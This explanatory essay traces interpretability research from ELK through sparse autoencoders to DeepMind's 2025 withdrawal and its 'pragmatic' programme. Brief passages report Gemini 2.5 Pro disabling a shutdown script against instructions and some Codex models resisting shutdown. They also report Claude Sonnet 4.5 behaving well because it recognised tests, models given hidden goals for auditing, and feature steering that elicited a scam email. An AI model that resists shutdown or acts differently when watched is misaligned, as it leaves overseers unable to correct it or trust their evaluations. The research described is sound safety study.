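The people drawn in by the 2022 contest left first, and the simplest explanation is that ARC closed the contest on 15 February and stopped paying for proposals. Three years later, the Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimated that between one and ten full-time researchers were working on the agenda that grew out of ELK. That number is not directly comparable with the contest's 197 entries, most of which probably took days or weeks. If ARC mainly wanted to find recruits, it had asked for only a short burst of interest. Jacob Hilton won prizes and is now ARC's vice-president of research. Marks went to Anthropic, and Hoagy Cunningham, another winner, helped write one of the first papers on using SAEs to interpret language models.

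People who wanted to continue working on ELK had little to experiment on. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into tests on current models. ARC had said much the same in 2022. This gave experimenters a good reason to work on something else, regardless of what others were doing. Contest money and the excitement in Berkeley explain the sudden arrival of so many people better than any result does, because ARC had published a problem but no evidence that anyone could solve it.

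The term "eliciting latent knowledge" is also used less now, although related work continues under other names. In 2023 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, published tests for "measurement tampering", in which an AI makes several sensors falsely show a good result. This problem closely resembles the example of the diamond in the vault.

Even at ARC, the agenda has changed in more than name. *A Mike's-Eye View* lists five ingredients ARC needs, and the one that would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons is marked optional and is mostly on hold. Its author can't say how it would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. ARC has also recently spent very little time on how to reward an AI for improving the world rather than just for persuading the user that it has. ARC has set aside these parts of the plan, which are the closest to the original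 question, because it thinks it must first learn to explain a neural network at all. It has neither solved ELK nor shown that a solution is impossible.

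## The rise of sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

While ARC worked on a theory of explanations, mechanistic interpretability researchers were trying to interpret trained networks directly. Between 2022 and 2024, many of them came to hope that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would list the concepts active inside a model.

### Why neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, that changes from layer to layer. The obvious way to interpret activations is to find which texts make each neuron's activation large, but often those texts have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

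The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It assumes that a concept, or "feature", corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons. A space with 512 dimensions can fit only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions will sometimes confuse features, but it can tolerate this if few are active at once. For example, text is rarely both Korean and an HTTP request. In 2022 Anthropic researchers showed in "Toy Models of Superposition" that small artificial networks learn to represent features this way.

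Anthropic also tried training models without superposition, but the models' neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why using an example network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, each call for a different next token. The network is trained to reduce its loss, which is the average of −ln(probability it gave the right token).

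- If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise. Its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Researchers would have to separate the features after training.

### How an SAE works

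An SAE learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Let *x* be the activation, *d*ᵢ the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ the strength of that feature:

encoder: *f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

decoder: *x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by *λ*, penalises using many features. Training adjusts the vectors *w* and *d* and the offsets *b* and *c*, with each *d* held at length 1.

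Suppose a model has two neurons but three features: Korean text in the direction (0.6, 0.8), citations in the direction (0.8, −0.6) and HTTP requests in the direction (−1, 0). The first neuron responds to both Korean and citations. For simplicity, let the encoder use the same vectors as the decoder, with all offsets at zero and *λ* = 1. The activation is (3, 4).

1. The encoder gives Korean a strength of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and citations 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. HTTP requests come out at −3, which the encoder replaces with 0.
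2. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction.
3. The loss is 0 + 5 = 5.

Strengths of 8, 4 and 5 would also add up to (3, 4), but their penalty would be 17. The penalty therefore favors the simpler description, that the text is Korean. Because of the penalty, training also leads the SAE to underestimate strengths, a side effect called shrinkage. For example, lowering the strength of Korean to 4.5 would raise the error to 0.25 but reduce the loss to 4.75.

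An SAE can learn a feature for Korean text without anyone specifying that concept in advance. Researchers work out what a feature means afterwards, by reading the texts that activate it. With a linear probe, the researcher chooses the concept first, collects labelled examples and trains a weighted sum of the activations to tell them apart. SAEs therefore appealed to safety researchers, who might not know in advance which concepts to look for.

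### The first results

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using SAEs to undo superposition in a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied SAEs to two small models. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it and then use the description to predict when the feature would be active in other text. A score of 1 meant the predictions matched perfectly.

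SAE features scored higher for interpretability, on average, than neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods. But the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so SAE features were "highly interpretable" only in comparison with the alternatives.

Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a more detailed study of a one-layer model. In their main experiment, an SAE turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One of the researchers rated the interpretability of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 was quite interpretable. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated one particular feature. When the SAE's reconstruction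 replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit it got from that layer.

The team also checked whether the SAE was only finding patterns in the text. They shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained another SAE on the result. Most of the new SAE's features responded to single tokens or made little sense. This supported the team's view that the original features reflected something the model had learned. Automated scores are less reliable evidence of this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that such scores were similar for trained and randomised models in several later tests.

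### Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. This answered a possible remaining objection, that the method might work only on small models.

One feature was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Turning up a feature for sycophantic praise made Claude call a user an "unmatched genius" when the user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Turning up another feature made it write a scam email it would normally have refused to write.

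These experiments showed that changing a feature could change behaviour predictably, but they were weaker evidence that Claude normally used the feature that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample in which editing a direction changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the edit. Templeton and colleagues were also cautious about interpreting their deception features, because a model can represent the concept of lying when it is not lying.

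OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

| Date | Work | Model | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | In the main readability test, twice as many features as dimensions |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 features |
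| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million features |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million features |
| July 2024 | Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Over 30 million features in total |

The largest SAEs captured less than their feature counts suggest. In Anthropic's 34-million-feature SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. That left roughly 12 million live features, compared with 2.7 million in an SAE one-eighth the size. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and they explained at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activations. OpenAI found that when it replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

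### What counted as progress

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory. They relied instead on reading features by hand, on reconstruction error and on how often features were active. By 2024 researchers could treat the training loss as the measure to improve. Templeton and colleagues found that it fell predictably as they used more computing power, which helped them plan larger SAEs. But they admitted it was unclear whether a lower loss was "getting at the fundamental thing we care about".

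Much of the research that followed tried to improve reconstruction with the same number of active features. OpenAI's version kept only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, which removed the need for the penalty. DeepMind changed the encoder to reduce shrinkage. These were technical improvements, but Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a good reconstruction, a readable feature, a faithful account of the model's computation and a useful tool are separate achievements, so evidence for one does not establish the others.

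Few researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods on useful tasks. Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison, computing directions by subtracting Claude's activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. But they used only the few examples that had helped them find the SAE feature, which favoured the SAE because it had already been trained on a huge amount of text. They acknowledged that the advantage might not matter in practice. In a post about their 2025 tests, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote that SAEs had been the "hot topic" in the field for a year and a half with few rigorous comparisons of this kind.

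### Early warnings

Some researchers found problems with SAEs well before 2025. Linear probes had already shown that Othello-GPT, a small model that had learned to play the board game Othello, represented the board. Robert Aizi reported in 2024 that SAEs found only 9 of 180 features of that board. Wes Gurnee found that an SAE's errors disturbed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did, so the part that SAEs missed was important to those predictions.

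David Chanin and colleagues described "feature absorption" later that year. A feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake", because the feature for "snake" already carries that information and training penalizes activating both. For the same reason, an inactive "deception" feature wouldn't prove that a model had no deceptive plan.

Anthropic's researchers themselves thought it quite likely that they had found only a tiny fraction of Claude's features. Finding all of them with the methods of the time would have taken much more computing power than training Claude. They also suspected that many features were spread across several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer could not fully capture them.

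Researchers knew of these warnings. Templeton and colleagues briefly cited both Aizi and Gurnee in a survey of related work. Researchers usually treated each problem as a defect that a better SAE might fix. That was reasonable for such a new method, and it worked fairly well for shrinkage. But better reconstruction could not show whether a list of features would help make a model safer.

### Why so many people joined

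The results gave researchers a good reason to pursue SAEs. Scaling was a clear test that the method could have failed, so its success on Claude was evidence that SAEs could work on the most capable models. It was much weaker evidence that they would be useful there. Several other things also made the work attractive.

SAEs became easy to use. Cunningham and colleagues published their code, other researchers released SAEs for GPT-2, and the website Neuronpedia let anyone browse features without training an SAE. Kantamneni and Engels found this convenience valuable even where simpler methods could eventually give similar results. But easy-to-use tools can also make an agenda look more successful than its findings alone would.

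The demonstrations were also unusually easy to enjoy, and much more memorable than a measure like reconstruction error. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge and claimed to be the bridge itself. Simon Willison, in a blog post also called *Scaling Monosemanticity*, welcomed "big advances" and picked out "delightful snippets" about sycophancy.

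SAE projects suited newcomers too. A junior researcher could modify the encoder, train it on a small model and measure the effect without settling arguments about AGI. Cunningham did his work partly through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and Kantamneni and Engels later did theirs in Nanda's group there.

Anthropic's example probably mattered too, since the company had made scaling SAEs a major priority and nobody outside it could repeat its experiments on Claude. Other groups were not simply copying Anthropic, though. Sharkey's group had published first, and OpenAI and DeepMind added evidence that SAEs could scale by running experiments on their own models. But the teams mostly used similar measures of success, so their agreement provided little evidence about whether SAEs were useful.

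Nanda, whose DeepMind team built Gemma Scope, later said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he doesn't think he "learned that much in the first half of 2024". His team could improve its "pretty mediocre metrics" without finding out whether the technique helped. He was defending a new approach, which gave him a reason to be hard on the old one, but he was also criticising his own work. Gemma Scope came out just after those six months, so newcomers received hundreds of free SAEs before the team that made them had properly tested what they were good for.

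## The negative results of 2025 and DeepMind's withdrawal

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAEs its main focus in 2024. In March 2025 it published an experiment testing whether they were useful in practice, and announced that it was turning to other research.

SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Smith and colleagues therefore looked for a task that would matter even to people with no interest in interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with a task as difficult as detecting a deceptive model, they should already help with easier ones.

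### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect from a model's activations whether a user wanted help with something harmful. A request still counted as harmful if the user disguised it with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals) and the model complied.

The team expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use any information in the activations, including coincidental patterns in the training data. If most of the harmful examples happened to end in a full stop, the probe might learn to detect full stops and then fail on data without that pattern. A probe limited to a few SAE features, such as "violence" or "danger", seemed less likely to rely on such patterns.

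Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a model with about nine billion parameters. They had 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 "out-of-distribution" prompts, which came from different collections and used different jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

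A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features was almost perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

One possible explanation for the gap between Gemma Scope's SAEs and the linear probe was that the SAEs had not been trained on the model's side of a conversation. The team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well.

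The SAEs also lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals, its score fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. With a drop of 0.048, a probe that had ranked one pair of prompts in a thousand wrongly would get about one in twenty wrong.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless collection contained questions. Removing such clues also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them, so the final scores slightly understate what the SAEs contributed.

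### Probing, steering and unlearning

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets, with tasks such as identifying whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether a sentence was grammatical. They also made the tasks harder by providing few examples, making one class rare, corrupting the labels, or testing on a different kind of text from the training data.

In most of these tests, they asked whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured it on fresh test data. If they had picked the winner by its test score, a larger collection of methods would have had an unfair advantage, because one of them would probably do well by luck.

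Adding SAE probes gave no overall improvement under any of the difficult conditions. SAE probes beat the baselines only 2.2% of the time. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that use every token of a prompt, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 datasets. The SAE win rate rose to 19.6% when the baselines used only the last token, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use every token too.

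One SAE feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the feature's score fell to 0.64, so it was responding much more to the English phrase than to the idea of a living room.

Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Several promising results disappeared only when they looked for a stronger baseline, so a less careful study could easily have reported success.

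*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods of steering, in which researchers alter a model's activations to bring a chosen concept into its answers. It used 500 concepts from Gemma Scope. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. The paper also tested how well each method could detect the concepts in text.

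| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The SAEs' poor detection score was largely a problem of finding the right feature, since using labelled examples to choose features raised it from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels they relied on often missed abstract concepts. Choosing better features did not improve steering in their tests, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought SAEs close to a standard fine-tuning method by selecting and labelling features differently. The linear probe was good at detection but even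 worse than SAEs at steering. Prompting, the simplest way to make a model talk about something, scored higher than SAEs on both tasks, as did the difference between average activations.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from small Gemma models while keeping their other knowledge. They measured this with multiple-choice questions, counting only those that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which excluded lucky guesses.

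Whenever a chosen biology feature became active, Farrell and colleagues forced it to a negative value. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect. One feature could remove some of the biology knowledge with few side effects, but removing more required several features at once. This damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects more than an existing fine-tuning method did, although it seemed to interfere less with the model's predictions of ordinary text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or their way of using them would have to change substantially.

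### Why the team withdrew

Smith and colleagues did not consider any of these results decisive, because a single failure might only mean that the task didn't suit SAEs. They were more worried by the lack of clear successes. If SAEs were a major advance, researchers who had studied them intensively for over a year should have found convincing uses without much trouble.

SAEs had some successes, but the ones with clear comparisons were mostly in narrow settings. In one, SAEs helped stop a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The team thought SAEs might capture such a simple concept unusually easily. It was more hopeful about using them to audit models or suggest hypotheses about a dataset.

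The team thought that so much work on one method made most sense if the method might transform the rest of interpretability. It concluded that the field had over-invested because a tool that was sometimes helpful deserved less work.

Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAE research if they found an especially important and tractable question, or if somebody made significant progress on the method's main flaws. They saw Matryoshka SAEs as a good sign, because this modest change to the training method seemed to reduce feature absorption. They wanted other researchers to spend less time improving reconstruction and more time finding out why SAEs failed at practical tasks. Their conditions for returning are sensible but too vague for an outsider to tell when they have been met.

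Nanda was blunter in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a public conversation with Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research. Clymer asked whether the team had given up on SAEs, and Nanda answered, "Basically." He said he would love to change his mind, but that no ongoing work he knew of seemed likely to persuade him.

Nanda's account also suggests that the team had already lost its greatest hope for SAEs before the experiment. He had first hoped that the right SAE would perfectly reveal a model's true concepts. After becoming pessimistic about that, he hoped that imperfect SAEs might still be useful for real tasks, and the experiment tested this second hope.

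The team planned to study how training changes a model, to examine models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and to interpret models that reason at length before answering. That December, Nanda described a broader shift towards work that researchers could check on existing models.

### Did the experiment test the right thing?

Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might have lost the comparison. In his view, the team had tested whether a classifier works better on unfamiliar data when it uses only a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs accurately describe a model.

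Suppose an SAE lists every concept the model uses, and the list doesn't include "harmful intent" as the people who labelled the data understood it. The closest concept is "requests I should refuse", which agrees with the labels 95% of the time. A linear probe can combine this concept with traces of many others until it fits the labels almost perfectly. The probe would then outperform the SAE feature, even though the feature described the model correctly. A reader of the DeepMind post made a similar argument and suggested that predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would refuse, would be a fairer test.

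Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point, writing that they were now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Nanda replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method that misses it is less useful whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but the gap was large. He added that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind, and that his team disagreed about how much weight to give it.

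Marks is right that the result is only weak evidence on whether SAE features are real parts of a model's thinking. The objection is weaker against the team's practical conclusion, and it doesn't explain the poor results on steering and unlearning, where researchers changed the features directly.

Marks also thought the team had overlooked the best use for interpretability. In some important cases, nobody can provide the labelled examples that a linear probe needs. He gave the example of telling whether a model reports what it believes or what it thinks people believe, which is the central problem in ELK. If researchers could read the concepts a classifier used, they might be able to remove the wrong ones without any labels.

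Marks's team had used SAEs to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that guessed people's occupations. He admitted that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three datasets by having a language model discard features that looked irrelevant. This improved two of the probes by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost on unfamiliar data. Both examples are small, so they leave Marks's larger claim mostly untested.

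### How far the results should change someone's mind

The effect of several weak results depends heavily on whether they are independent. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that SAEs will transform interpretability. She considers each negative result 0.6 times as likely if they will as if they won't. For example, she might expect such a result 48% of the time if SAEs are transformative and 80% of the time if they aren't. After *n* independent results, her odds are:

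odds = 1 × 0.6ⁿ

Four results give odds of about 0.13 to 1, or a probability of 11%. If the studies overlap so much that they count as only two, the odds are 0.36 to 1, or a probability of 26%.

| Independent results | Chance that SAEs are transformative |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 11% |

The four studies shared a good deal.

| Study | Task | Models | SAEs | People in common with the DeepMind study |
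|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful intent | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, including versions with extra chat training | |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probing | Mainly Gemma 2 9B; also Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma Scope; Llama Scope | Rajamanoharan and Nanda are authors of both |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering and detection | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma Scope | No shared authors, but Nanda advised on choosing features |
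| Farrell and colleagues | Unlearning | Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Their own; Gemma Scope | Arthur Conmy is an author of both |

All four studies used Gemma Scope, so one flaw in those SAEs could have affected every study. Such a flaw is unlikely to fully explain the negative results, because Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model with different SAEs, and Farrell and colleagues trained some of their own. None of the studies used a model with more than about nine billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about SAEs on the largest models.

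Two of the studies addressed almost the same question about probes, while steering and unlearning were different tasks. Counting two or three independent results therefore seems fairer than counting four, and would leave the researcher between 18% and 26%.

She should also count the successes. If she thinks the regular-expression result is 1.2 times as likely in a world where SAEs are transformative as in one where they aren't, her 26% rises to 30%. All these numbers are illustrative, but they show why the overlap matters. Someone who treats the studies as four separate failures ends up less than half as confident that SAEs are transformative as someone who treats them as two.

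A fall from 50% to 26% would roughly halve the expected gain from working on SAEs. That supports the team's view that the field should invest less, but it does not imply that everybody should stop. It could still justify one team moving nearly all its effort to another project that now looked better.

### Learning or herding?

The order of events supports the view that DeepMind was learning from evidence rather than following fashion. Farrell and colleagues published in October 2024, Wu and colleagues in January 2025 and Kantamneni and colleagues in February, all before DeepMind's announcement in March. DeepMind also appears to have been the first of the laboratories behind the large SAE releases to announce a withdrawal, so it wasn't copying another of them.

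Many of the researchers would also have preferred a different result. The DeepMind team had invested heavily in the method it was criticising. Kantamneni and Engels had published a more favourable post about SAE probes a few months earlier, and their view became more negative as they improved their tests.

But these people did not form their opinions independently, since Nanda contributed to three of the four studies. He recalled becoming less certain about SAEs "along with a decent chunk of the field", which doesn't establish whether people were reacting to the same evidence or to one another. The team also hadn't said publicly what result would make it stop. It published its prediction, the prediction's failure and its decision at the same time.

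The basic complaint also predated 2025. In May 2024, *EIS XIII* (2024), a commentary on Anthropic's work, argued that illustrative examples had not yet shown SAEs to be competitive at tasks that could improve safety. Another researcher recalled, in a comment on the DeepMind post, that a project in the 2023 MATS programme had found linear probes to be excellent classifiers. That result appeared only as one figure in a larger paper.

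The 2025 studies provided measurements that the earlier critics lacked. But linear probes were already familiar and took little compute, so researchers could have run many of the same comparisons in 2024. The delay suggests that enthusiasm influenced the rise of SAEs more than fashion influenced DeepMind's withdrawal.

Not everyone followed DeepMind immediately. Marks still saw SAEs as a useful way of grouping a model's activations, though he accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of its concepts had "a big update to make". Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, defended the broader search for methods that could find something new without labelled examples. Conmy, who had worked on two of the negative studies, thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the effort the field put into them. One would expect such disagreement when evidence is real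 but inconclusive.

Dan Hendrycks, who was already promoting a rival method called representation engineering, nevertheless cited both DeepMind's decision itself and its harmful-intent experiment as reasons to be sceptical of mechanistic interpretability. The forum post *SAE vs. RepE* quotes his argument. One reply recommended the DeepMind post as a good critique but still favoured SAE research that fixed known problems or used strong baselines.

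DeepMind's decision to withdraw is some additional evidence, but it rested partly on the experiment and the other three studies. Listing the withdrawal alongside those results therefore counts much of the same evidence twice.

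## Interpretability after the withdrawal, 2025 to 2026

DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research on the basis of a few studies, none of which used a large model. Over the next year or so, the team settled on a different way of working, while other researchers ran new tests on SAEs.

### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In July 2025 Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. He had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but now expected interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several. Wiblin summarized the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

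That December his team published a programme it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start with a problem that matters for AGI safety, such as models detecting when they are being tested. They then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress on the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought or training a linear probe, and use more elaborate ones only if those fail. They can also explore without a task in mind, but the team aims to check for signs of success within two weeks and drop the idea if there are none.

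The team's main example came from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference as the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda emphasised how crude this method was. SAEs did not beat it, although in 2024 his team would have expected them to make it easier to steer a model away from such an abstract concept. The direction Anthropic subtracted might contain something related to misbehaviour, so removing it could have caused some of the misbehaviour the researchers measured, but the DeepMind team doubts this.

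Another example did not require access to the model's activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told, while solving maths problems, that it would soon shut down, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even though the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read its chain of thought and found that it was trying to finish the problems. It always complied once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over everything else. This explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted despite the same instruction.

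### Objections to the programme

A proxy task can stop tracking the problem it stands for. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only works when a model writes "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that lied without announcing it. The team advises researchers to keep checking their proxies against the real problem. But that problem usually concerns future systems, so the check depends on the kind of judgement that proxy tasks were meant to constrain.

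One critic argued that the programme judges interpretability by the wrong standard. Studying a model's internals takes more work than prompting it, so if each project has to beat prompting on some task, only projects that improve a score will survive, whether or not they explain anything. The critic pointed to a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that the descriptions could include things that aren't in the activations. The method might be useful for monitoring while revealing little about how the model works.

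The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The DeepMind team admires this work but notes that these researchers could search the training data, which contained some obviously suspicious documents, so part of their success may have come from good searching.

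Others objected that major discoveries rarely start from a plan for impact. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team accepts that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They argue that curiosity already draws too many people to undirected research, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. They also admit they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

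The Claude example, the programme's best, gives the critics some support because the team behind it doesn't follow one of the programme's main recommendations. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work, told the DeepMind researchers that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way. His team prefers to play with a puzzling behaviour until it understands what is happening.

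### Comparing SAEs with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an SAE can do well on the usual measures, such as reconstruction, without finding the right features.

The first test used artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features from a list of 3,200. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. All four types of SAE tested on this version explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each sample, recovered 43%. The claim that "SAEs recover 9% of features" therefore leaves out TopK. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered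 99.9% of them, while one of the other types recovered three out of 3,200.

The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. In this experiment, the most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE could get a good reconstruction score by learning those and approximating the rest. This would be a serious weakness for safety research if the features that matter, such as one for deception, are rare.

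Nobody knows the right list of features for a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they had deliberately restricted:

- *Frozen decoder:* each feature has a random direction that training cannot change.
- *Frozen encoder:* each feature responds to a random pattern in the activations, and training can adjust only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.
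- *Soft-frozen decoder:* each feature starts with a random direction and must stay close to it. Its cosine similarity to the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, cannot fall below 0.8.

The scores below are for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B. The detection test measures how well a single feature recognises a concept, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test measures how well an edit changes one fact without disturbing others, for example by moving Paris to Japan in the model's answers while keeping French as the language spoken there.

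| SAE | Variation explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On an automated test of interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on every test. Across all their models and baselines, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

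The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point and still have one of 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE could still learn a good deal from training.

Even so, the results support DeepMind's complaint that it learned little from improving the standard measures. If an SAE with random directions scores nearly as well on detection as a trained one, a slightly better detection score is weak evidence that a new SAE has found better features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

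### A second attempt at steering

When Jørgensen and Hansen brought SAEs close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights, in May 2026, they had changed several parts of the procedure:

- *Labels.* Wu and colleagues had relied on descriptions of features written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.
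- *Selection.* They excluded rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.
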